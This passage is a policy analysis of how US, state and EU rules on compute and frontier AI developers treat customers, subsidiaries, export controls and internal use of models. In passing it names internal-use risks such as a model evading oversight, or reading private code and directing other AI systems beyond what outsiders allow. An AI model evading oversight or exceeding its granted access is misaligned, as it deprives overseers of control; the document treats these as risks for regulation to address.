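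The operator had duties only "when a customer utilizes compute resources" sufficient to train a model covered by the bill. In that case, it had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. It also had to keep records for seven years, give them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's models promptly. Meta could train its own models on a huge cluster it operated without having any of these duties, because the training involved no customer.

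The bill did not define "customer", so a court might have accepted that an AI lab was the customer of a sister company. The federal proposal leaves less room for that reading because it requires a contract. But the bill required operators to record items such as credit card numbers and "the means and source of payment", which suggests that the customer was an outside buyer. Legislative staff seem to have read the clause the same way. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it a set of "know your customer" requirements, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described an earlier version as regulating "those providing the computing power".

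The difference between offering and operating would matter most for arrangements like Anthropic Direct. If a contractor runs a cluster for a developer in a rented building, the contractor is plausibly the operator and the developer its customer. California's clause could then apply even though the contractor owns neither the building nor the chips. If the developer took over running the cluster, it would be an operator without a customer, and the duty would no longer apply.

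The size threshold would also have left out some clusters, rented or owned. To meet the bill's definition, a computing cluster needed a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations that takes 90 days at 34% of peak speed needs only about 3.8 × 10^19, less than two-fifths of the threshold. At the same efficiency, a cluster just large enough to meet the definition would finish the run in about 34 days. The bill did not specify a numerical precision, and chips perform more operations per second at lower precision, so a smaller cluster might still have met the threshold if its capacity was measured that way.

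SB 1047 also contained something close to an anti-avoidance clause. It required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had "purposely and unreasonably" structured themselves to limit liability and this would frustrate penalties or other remedies. According to AGORA's text, the clause concerned who would be liable for a violation. It did not make a lab count as its sister company's customer, and an integrated company that had never restructured itself would not have met its conditions.

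The California bill also placed safety duties on developers, separate from the cluster clause. These duties applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in compute, calculated at the average market price of cloud compute, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by owning its chips. The drafters thus had a way to price internal compute, but they did not use it to bring internal users under the cluster clause.

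### The proposal's status and the risk of relabelling

Neither text took effect. The federal proposal drew on two executive orders, and President Trump has since revoked the later one, Executive Order 14110. That order was the basis for the proposal's identity checks by foreign resellers and its reports on AI training, which were the part most relevant to frontier AI.

The other identity checks rest on Executive Order 13984, the only one of the two orders cited in the authority line at the start of the proposed regulations. The White House's 2025 message to Congress, *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, still cites 13984 as one of the orders behind the national emergency over cyberattacks, though it does not establish the order's status in late 2026. Commerce could perhaps finish the identification rule alone, but it would probably need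 a new order or a law from Congress to restore the training reports.

There is no sign that Commerce has issued a final rule. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a database entry from February 2026, lists no final version of the proposal. This is weak evidence because the tracker had not yet fetched the proposal's text, but it agrees with AGORA's listing.

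Since neither rule came into force, no company has had to relabel its training to escape one. Heim and colleagues present relabelling as a hypothetical, and the concern about it rests on the wording of the rules and the incentives of companies. The wording does create a risk, because a group could drop an internal contract, or a foreign developer could create an American subsidiary to rent the chips. The exemption for American accounts might then apply, unless an individual foreign owner held 25% of the subsidiary or had substantial control over it. The provider might still have to report training "on behalf of" the foreign parent, but the exemption and the reporting duty seem to conflict.

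The 2024 proposal created a weaker incentive to avoid reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that a training report would take a provider about 20 minutes. A developer would not spend billions of dollars on data centres to avoid that, although it might rewrite a contract to keep its training plans secret. The incentive would grow if a report could lead the government to delay or stop a run. But firms also build their own data centres for other reasons, and a rule based on customers would have missed Meta's in-house training from the first day.

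## Subsidiaries abroad and export controls

American export controls on AI chips apply to whoever receives and holds the chips, and until November 2026 they left renting largely unrestricted. Rules about cloud customers have the opposite gap, because they apply to whoever rents chips and miss a company that owns them. Chinese technology groups are the main test of both approaches, because they have subsidiaries abroad but can't freely buy the best American chips.

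### The headquarters test and why Chinese companies rent

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also wrote the 2024 cloud proposal, extended its October 2022 controls on chip exports to China. After that, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The requirement also covers a company whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its corporate group, has its headquarters there. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, confirms that this was the position before November 2026.

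A supplier therefore needs a licence to sell these chips to a Malaysian company that Alibaba owns outright, just as it would to ship them to Alibaba in China. Unlike the 2024 cloud proposal, this test does not treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate companies.

But the test applied only to exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the controls because the seller ships nothing to the user. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that cloud companies had relied on this view for nearly twenty years. Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary could not buy a thousand advanced chips without a licence, but an unrelated Malaysian company could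 buy them and rent them to Alibaba. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly to meet demand for such rentals.

Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Chinese companies could also rent from American data centres, but Tan suggests that they mostly prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside its own country.

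### What is known about Alibaba and ByteDance

Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance "seem to have primarily relied" on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. He calls the evidence that Chinese companies use third-country data centres "solid", but is more cautious about these two. His article draws on others' reporting and gives no chip counts, contracts or usage records for either company.

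The figures for other Chinese companies are more specific. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tan considers these enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company covers 15,000 B200 chips, which equal about 34,000 H100s by BIS's measure of chip performance. They could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over five months at the efficiency that Heim and colleagues assumed.

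Later reports fit Tan's account. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to foreign data centres would make up about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of that remote capacity was in Southeast Asia. Sözcü's *Nvidia'dan kriz yaratacak hamle* cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance had also agreed to rent capacity from Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company.

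The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre that the Malaysian group YTL owns in the state of Johor, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026). Speedmatrix is a subsidiary of the Singaporean company Megaspeed. On 24 November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" that some of them were helping to divert chips to unauthorised users (*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, The Straits Times, 2026). American and Singaporean investigations were still under way.

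Both companies probably rent a lot of computing power in Southeast Asia, but it is much less certain which models they trained there and with how many chips. Almost all the evidence concerns rented chips, as one would expect if the headquarters test made buying difficult. Alibaba's cloud business has six data centres in Malaysia, but this does not show whether they hold advanced American chips. A Chinese parent training on chips held by its own foreign subsidiary is therefore more a test case for the rules' wording than a documented practice.

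### Attempts to control remote use

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with many exceptions. Approved data-centre companies could avoid individual licences if they accepted certain conditions. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), BIS designed these approvals so that the owner of the building, the owner of the chips and the user of the compute could be different companies.

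One condition limited how much of its computing power an approved American or allied company could install outside the United States and certain allied countries. The calculation included chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities", according to a copy of the regulations kept by CustomsMobile. A group could not avoid the limit by spreading chips among subsidiaries, and the limit applied whether the chips served customers or the group itself. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced models, which would have restricted training for Chinese companies in foreign data centres. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

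BIS's May 2025 guidance was narrower. In it, BIS warned against supplying chips or services to IaaS providers that train models "for or on behalf of" companies headquartered in China. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS treated such work as a warning sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and said foreign companies training models that could support such uses might be added to the trade blacklist. The guidance did not require a licence for ordinary commercial training. The November 2026 rule has overtaken much of the guidance, whose formal status is unclear.

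In January 2026 BIS set conditions for licences to export certain advanced chips to China. The recipient must have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised parties from accessing the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register notice (2026). This condition applies to chips inside China, so it does not cover those held by a Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would change the law itself. It would let BIS control a foreign person's access to chips "through a network connection" from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that using the chips could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill's definition of this access names cloud computing as one example of a network connection and doesn't require a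 sale, contract or account.

The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is narrower. It covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or certain other countries, but only if they use a "cloud infrastructure service". The bill bases that term on the definition of IaaS from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. Any controls would end after ten years. The Senate had passed neither version by mid-November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it acts first. Either version would only give BIS the power to write rules, so nothing would change for data centres until BIS used that power.

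BIS went ahead without Congress and issued an interim rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power "to or for" certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Knowing" is as broad here as in the 2024 proposal. A data centre that already served such companies has 90 days to obtain a licence if it wants to continue.

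BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of chip speed, or about 758 H100s. At the efficiency assumed above, that many chips would need nearly twenty years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS counts the capacity of separate sites together if they share work over a network, so a company can't stay below the limit by splitting a cluster in two.

### When a parent uses its subsidiary's chips

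Suppose a Chinese group has a Malaysian subsidiary that holds 2,000 H100s, perhaps because it bought them before October 2023. Engineers in Beijing log in over the group's private network and train a model. The companies have no contract for the work, and the subsidiary doesn't bill for it. The table shows how each rule would apply, based on an interpretation of its wording, since no court has decided such a case.

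| Rule | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 | Would it cover the parent's use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer proposal, 2024 | An American provider's dealings with foreign customers | Never finalised | No |
| Headquarters test, October 2023 | Delivery of chips to or for a company with a Chinese parent | In force | Only when the subsidiary acquires the chips |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Delivery of chips, with limits on some owners | Mostly rescinded | Only when the subsidiary acquires the chips |
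| Guidance, May 2025 | Supplying a provider that trains models for a Chinese company | Formal status unclear | Perhaps, as a warning sign |
| Licence conditions, January 2026 | Delivery of certain chips to China | In the licensing rules | No, because the chips are in Malaysia |
| House bill | Access by a foreign person over a network | Not law | Yes, if BIS wrote a rule using the full definition |
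| Senate bill | Access through a cloud infrastructure service | Not law | Unclear |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Access to or for a company with a Chinese parent | In force | Probably yes |

The rule about customers does not cover this case for two reasons: the Malaysian subsidiary is not an American provider, and the parent is not its customer. A rule about access can cover it, because the engineers in Beijing use the chips over a network whether or not anyone pays.

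The November rule also applies here because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies to whoever holds the chips, even a company that had no part in importing them. If the Malaysian subsidiary had been running a local service and then gave its parent access, the change could require a licence even though the chips had not moved.

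The Senate bill is harder to apply. NIST's definition of IaaS refers to a "consumer" of computing resources, which suggests an outside buyer, but the same publication describes private clouds that serve the business units of a single organisation. A regulator could argue that the parent is using a private cloud, while the group could reply that its subsidiary only runs computers and offers no service.

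Joint ventures expose a weakness in the headquarters test. If a Chinese company and a Malaysian partner set up a joint company, the result may depend on which partner counts as its ultimate parent. If the Malaysian partner does, the joint company may be able to buy chips that a Chinese subsidiary could not. The November rule is harder to avoid this way because it also applies to the company that receives access. Once the Chinese partner gets more than the permitted amount of compute, the rule applies regardless of who controls the joint company.

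BIS argues that an older rule already covered some of these cases. In its view, exporters have needed a licence since 2023 if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its total compute. This reading would cover a joint venture that served mostly its Chinese partner, but not one that gave the partner 40% of its compute. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review describes them as retroactive. In May 2026, Tan described such rentals as perfectly legal.

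A rule triggered by access can also miss some cases. Suppose the Malaysian subsidiary's own staff train the model inside the data centre and send only the finished weights to Beijing. The House bill's definition would not apply, because nobody has used the chips from another location. The November rule might still apply, because it covers access provided "for" a Chinese company as well as "to" one, and the subsidiary has a Chinese parent. The diffusion rule's control on weights might have applied to sending the model to China, but BIS has removed that control.

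The November rule's wording on customer checks is narrower than its main prohibition. A chip supplier must obtain evidence from the data centre about whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control the data centre's "customers". BIS wants to stop groups from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", an aim close to that of the anti-avoidance clause missing from the 2024 cloud proposal. A data centre that serves only its parent could truthfully answer that it has no customers. The supplier should still notice a wholly owned subsidiary's parent, but it could more easily overlook a minority partner in a joint venture.

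The same parent could also use chips that its subsidiary holds in California. The headquarters test would not apply because nobody exported the chips, and the November rule covers only foreign data centres. Either version of the Remote Access Security Act could cover this case, although the doubt about the Senate's definition applies here too. The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes* reports that two senators have proposed a BIS review of whether American affiliates of blacklisted companies can obtain products that their foreign parents can't.

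None of these rules would cover Meta training its own models, because they apply only to foreign users or to companies with ties to particular countries. But Meta's AI lab and a parent company in Beijing can both have access to chips without being anyone's customer.

### Objections to controlling access

The new rule has already disrupted business in Southeast Asia. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that, within a week of the rule taking effect, four loans worth $7.8 billion for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. It adds that no deal had reportedly collapsed. According to Sözcü, server makers also told customers in four countries that shipments of Nvidia chips had stopped.

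Critics fear that data centres will turn to Chinese chips to avoid the cost of checking customers. Tan replies that Chinese suppliers face a severe shortage of chips for export in the near term. Supporters of the controls also argue that Chinese companies could use rented American chips to train models that take sales from American developers. The losses to data centres are easier to document than the benefit to American developers, which depends on how much the controls slow Chinese developers.

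Tan raises another possible drawback. American intelligence agencies may be able to learn about Chinese AI development through American cloud companies, and they would lose this source if Chinese developers stopped renting from those companies. A developer that moved to its own chips in China would have no outside provider. The public doesn't know how valuable this information is, and the argument is weaker for rentals from Asian companies that the US government can't easily compel to hand over data.

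Other governments object to American rules that govern data centres on their territory, and China may also retaliate. In 2025, the United States extended export controls to subsidiaries majority-owned by Chinese companies. China responded by restricting exports of rare earths, although American tariffs also contributed to that decision. Both sides later suspended these measures for a year.

BIS replies that access to a chip over the internet can defeat the purpose of a ban on exporting it. Its announcement (BIS, 2026) describes the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, made a similar case in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Malaysia told its data centres to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres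 must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has said it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions, so Malaysia may have had little choice.

These replies do not settle whether BIS has the legal power to regulate access. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The bill's Senate sponsors also said that existing export control law does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). A company challenging the rule could use both points against BIS.

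Enforcement may be the hardest problem. Tan notes that BIS already struggles to police hardware shipments, and that renters can use shell companies, hide their location or divide a job among several data centres. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Malaysian trade ministry did not yet know which Chinese customers the country's data centres served. An analyst quoted in the article said that colocation companies may not know who ultimately uses the machines.

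The rule partly addresses this by putting the burden on suppliers. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. Tan suggests focusing on known blacklisted companies and auditing renters above a compute threshold, which would give officials fewer cases to examine.

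An exception for recommendation systems lets a foreign data centre provide any amount of compute to a Chinese company without a licence. The company must use the compute only to rank or suggest commercial products, services or content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Someone would still have to check that the company was not also using the same chips to train a language model.

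Pressure on suppliers works best when a data centre's operator wants more chips. Under the rule, data centres that continue without a licence may face "future export restrictions", which matters a great deal to a cloud company that plans to expand. A subsidiary that already has enough chips and serves only its parent has less to lose. It may also hold the only records of who used the chips.

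## Rules that bind the developer or the owner directly

A law can avoid the question of who counts as a customer by placing its duties on the company that trains the model or owns the cluster. Meta has no outside provider for most of its training, but it trains models and owns clusters, and cancelling an internal contract would not change that.

A law that binds developers directly is the best reply to the worry about internal provision. A developer also knows things that a cloud company can't see, such as which data it used and how the model performed in safety tests. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could deal with each one individually. If developers obey such a law, identity checks by providers may seem an expensive way to collect information the government already has.

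Several governments have written rules of this kind since 2023. Most close the customer gap, but some leave another because their main duties begin only when a developer releases a model.

### The federal reports on training runs and clusters

Executive Order 14110 created two separate duties that applied whether or not there was a customer. The first covered companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. These companies had to report on their training runs, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. The second required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report it.

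The Commerce Department conducted a mandatory survey in January 2024. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* notes that both major developers and compute providers responded. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed making this reporting regular.

Under the rule proposed in the Federal Register (2024), a "covered U.S. person" would email BIS every quarter about any training run of more than 10^26 operations and any new cluster above a set size. The notice would include plans for the next six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

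The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the rule as one for leading AI developers and cloud providers. The rule's wording is broader, because any company that comes into possession of a large cluster must report it, even if the company doesn't rent it to anyone. Meta would have reported both its training runs and its new clusters. When OpenAI trained on a rented cluster, OpenAI would have reported the run and the cloud company the cluster. In all six settings used earlier to test the proposed rule on cloud customers, an American developer would have had to report a run above 10^26 operations.

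The proposal's definition of a covered US person included companies organised under American law, their foreign branches, and individuals in the United States, but not companies organised abroad. If a British lab trained a model on its American parent's cluster, the parent would have had to report the cluster, but it could have argued that the lab conducted the training run. The proposal had no clause on affiliates to settle this. The proposed rule on cloud customers focused on foreign users, so each proposal would have filled some of the other's gaps, but a foreign developer with its own chips in the United States could have escaped both.

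BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies. This is far more than the 20 minutes BIS estimated for a cloud provider's training report, but very little for a company that spends billions of dollars on compute.

President Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 removed the basis for most of the proposal. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as not finalised, based on a copy from November 2024, and there is no sign that BIS finished it afterwards. The proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry and inspect companies' records and premises. While that Act remains in force, a future president could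 probably restore the reports by a new order.

### How a cluster could stay below the threshold

The threshold for reporting a cluster was the same as in California's SB 1047, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, and had the same weakness. At 34% utilisation, a cluster at the threshold performs 3.4 × 10^19 useful operations per second and completes 10^26 operations in about 34 days. A company with a cluster just below the threshold could therefore finish a reportable training run in about five weeks without having to report the cluster. A cluster half that size would need about ten weeks.

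The developer would still have had to report the run, because that duty depended on total operations, not on the size of the cluster. But BIS would have had less to check the report against. If the developer had falsely reported a total of 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold for training runs, BIS might not have known that the cluster existed.

Even when a company reported a cluster, BIS would have learned only its capacity. A cluster at the threshold could complete about ten runs of 10^26 operations in a year, or spend the whole year answering users' requests.

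The BIS proposal counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations. It required companies to ignore "sparsity", a technique that skips calculations involving zeros and can make a chip's advertised speed look much higher. But it did not specify a numerical precision, which leaves the same uncertainty as in California's SB 1047. It also treated machines as one cluster only if links faster than 300 gigabits per second connected them. An owner could therefore have stayed below the threshold by using slower links between two halves of a data centre, though this would probably have made it harder to use both halves for one training run.

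### Three state laws on frontier developers

With the federal reports gone, the main American rules that bind frontier developers directly are state laws. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and a second law amended it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some of the Illinois law's duties begin a year later.

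All three laws define a developer by what it trains. In the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. Chip ownership makes no difference. A company can become a frontier developer as soon as it starts training, if it intends to use that much compute.

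The total includes later stages of training. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text and another 5 × 10^25 to improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores for its answers. The combined 1.2 × 10^26 operations exceed the state threshold. Under the 2024 federal proposal, the developer could have argued that it had conducted two training runs, each too small to require reporting.

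Most of the duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A lab with no revenue of its own would therefore count as large if it belonged to SpaceX. Steptoe suggests that affiliates could include major investors. But an investor would need control, and Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so they are probably not its affiliates. Anthropic would count as large anyway, because it earns far more than $500 million by itself.

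The laws add up affiliates' revenue but not their compute. If one company in a group carried out the first stage of training and its sister company carried out the second, each might argue that it had not used enough compute to be a frontier developer. That argument would be difficult to make in New York. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert", so the two companies could count as one developer. SB 53 has no such definition, so a California court would have to decide the question on some other basis.

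Each law also covers models that a developer uses only inside the company. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, including risks from internal use such as a model evading oversight. The laws define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must describe how it reviews its assessments before deploying a model or deciding to "use it extensively internally". It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

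Some of New York's duties help the state identify developers. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, and it can face a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to file one. The statement must list every owner of 5% or more if the developer is privately held, but only owners of 50% or more if the developer or its parent is publicly traded. A cloud company with a 10% stake in Anthropic would appear on the list while Anthropic was private but could drop off once Anthropic's shares were publicly traded. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

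Illinois adds an independent audit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other, so a cloud company could not audit a developer in which it owns shares. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework and related duties, such as sending the summaries on internal use, but would not necessarily measure how much compute the developer had used.

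None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the state how many chips it used, where they were or who owned them. New York's regulator could perhaps ask for this later, because the RAISE Act lets it consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency.

### The European Union's rules on releasing a model

The European Union's AI Act also applies whether developers rent compute or use their own. It covers companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they trained it. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will.

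Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Training a model does not count. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that this exemption is hard to reconcile with Article 3(11), which defines putting a system into service to include a company's "own use". A company might call its work research while the Commission calls it use. Article 3(11) only partly covers internal use, however, because it defines a term for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, whereas the duties for general-purpose models depend mainly on placing the model itself on the market.

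The Act's recitals, which explain its aims but do not create duties, address internal use more directly. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

The text alone doesn't settle whether the exemption for internal processes covers a model trained with 10^26 operations that the developer never releases and uses only to write code for its own research. The developer could rely on the exemption, and the Commission could reply that a model with systemic risk is never exempt. The Commission might also argue that the research is essential to the developer's next commercial model.

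An accompanying code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, goes further than the Act. Signatories agree to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if the model is never on sale. But they decide for themselves which risks are acceptable, and they have to send the regulator a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that when a model is used only inside the company, the regulator mostly receives a general description of the company's procedures.

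### The second internal-use gap

The customer gap depends on whose computers a company uses to train a model, while the gap in release-based laws depends on what the company does with the finished model. Either gap can occur without the other. If Meta trains a model in its own data centre and publishes it, a rule on cloud customers does not cover the training, but a rule on release applies. If Anthropic trains a model on rented chips and keeps it for its own staff, the cloud company has a customer to report, but the release rule does not apply.

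The table shows how much each of the rules in this section requires before release. None of them depends on a customer for compute.

| Rule | Who has the duties | What applies before release | What release adds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal | Whoever trains above 10^26 operations or holds a large cluster | Reports on training, security, tests and clusters | Nothing specific | Order revoked; rule apparently never finalised |
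| California's SB 53 | Whoever trains above 10^26 operations | Framework, summaries on internal use, incident reports | Public report on the model | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Public report on the model | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus an annual audit | Public report on the model | In force from 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
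| EU AI Act and code of practice | Whoever places a general-purpose model on the EU market | Notice to the Commission; for signatories, a risk framework and incident reports | Detailed report on the model from signatories | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 |

Kwon and Casper give several reasons to pay attention to unreleased models. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. A model inside the company may also be able to read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, which no outside customer could let it do. And when a company uses a model to speed up its own research, decisions about that model affect what the company later releases. These are good reasons not to use release as the test of risk, but they aren't evidence of how often internal use has caused harm.

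The state laws deal with internal use much better than a rule based on release alone, but they leave its limits vague. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensive" internal use, which might depend on how many employees use the model, for how long, or how much the company relies on the results. The public report is due only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a "third party", and none of the definitions says whether that includes a sister company. An AI lab might therefore give a model to a social network in the same group and argue that it had not deployed it. The same undefined term made it unclear whether a lab could be a sister company's customer under the cloud proposal.

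Internal use of a model may also have no clear starting date. A company tests the model, lets one team use it, and gradually gives it more tools and permissions. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a developer assesses in January and then adjusts daily throughout February. By March its abilities may be quite different, but if the developer treats each change as minor, none requires a new disclosure. Quarterly summaries will eventually reflect the changes, but they need not include the underlying test data.

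The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, defines developers broadly but would still leave this gap open. It would require developers of advanced models to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request, and forbid them to deploy a model without complying. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a company that kept its model to itself. That company would still have to answer the department's requests, but the department would first have to know to send them.

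Lawmakers could attach the main duties to training instead. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a developer should need a regulator's authorisation before starting any training run above a large compute threshold, and approval again before deployment. The proposal is based on how American regulators certify new types of aircraft. It would cover unreleased models from the beginning, but the paper names unsanctioned deployment, including inside the company, as one of the main difficulties. A developer could train a model with permission and start using it before approval, and an outsider might not notice.

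Kwon and Casper also acknowledge the risk of drawing the line too broadly. An experiment can be both research and useful work, and a rule that treated every test as deployment would burden ordinary research. Companies also have legitimate secrets. The confidential summaries in the state laws are meant to limit both problems, but a regulator can't check a summary without other information.

### What a provider's report would still add

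For rented compute, a provider could supply that information. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it used 5 × 10^25 operations to train its latest model. Its cloud company's records show that it rented a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 3.8 × 10^19 operations per second for 90 days, enough for about 10^26 operations at 34% utilisation. If all the chips were training that model, the developer's figure implies a utilisation of only 17%. There may be an innocent explanation, such as other experiments on the same cluster, but the regulator can now ask about the discrepancy, which it could not have found from the developer's figure alone.

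Provider reports can also reveal developers a regulator doesn't know about. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem: a regulator can't decide whether the law applies to a company without knowing how much compute the company has used, but may have no power to demand that information until it has decided. New York's disclosure statement helps only if developers file it. A cloud company that reports its very large customers gives the regulator a list of companies to contact, including foreign ones that may not think an American law applies to them.

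A provider can also act sooner, by cutting off the developer's access to the cluster, which would stop the training run. Under the RAISE Act, the maximum penalty for failing to send a required report is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer racing its competitors might accept such a fine, given that Anthropic's contract with SpaceX alone costs more than $1 billion a month.

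These advantages are much smaller for a company that supplies its own compute. Under Executive Order 14110, Meta itself would have reported both its training runs and its clusters. A company that understated a training run could prepare a cluster report to match. SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers and Illinois's outside audits offer some check on the developer, but neither gives the regulator an independent record of compute.

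Requiring these companies to report their clusters would still be useful because some of the facts are hard to hide. Satellite images, power contracts and chip sales can help a regulator judge whether a data centre's location and approximate size match what the owner reported. They reveal much less about how many operations were used to train a particular model.

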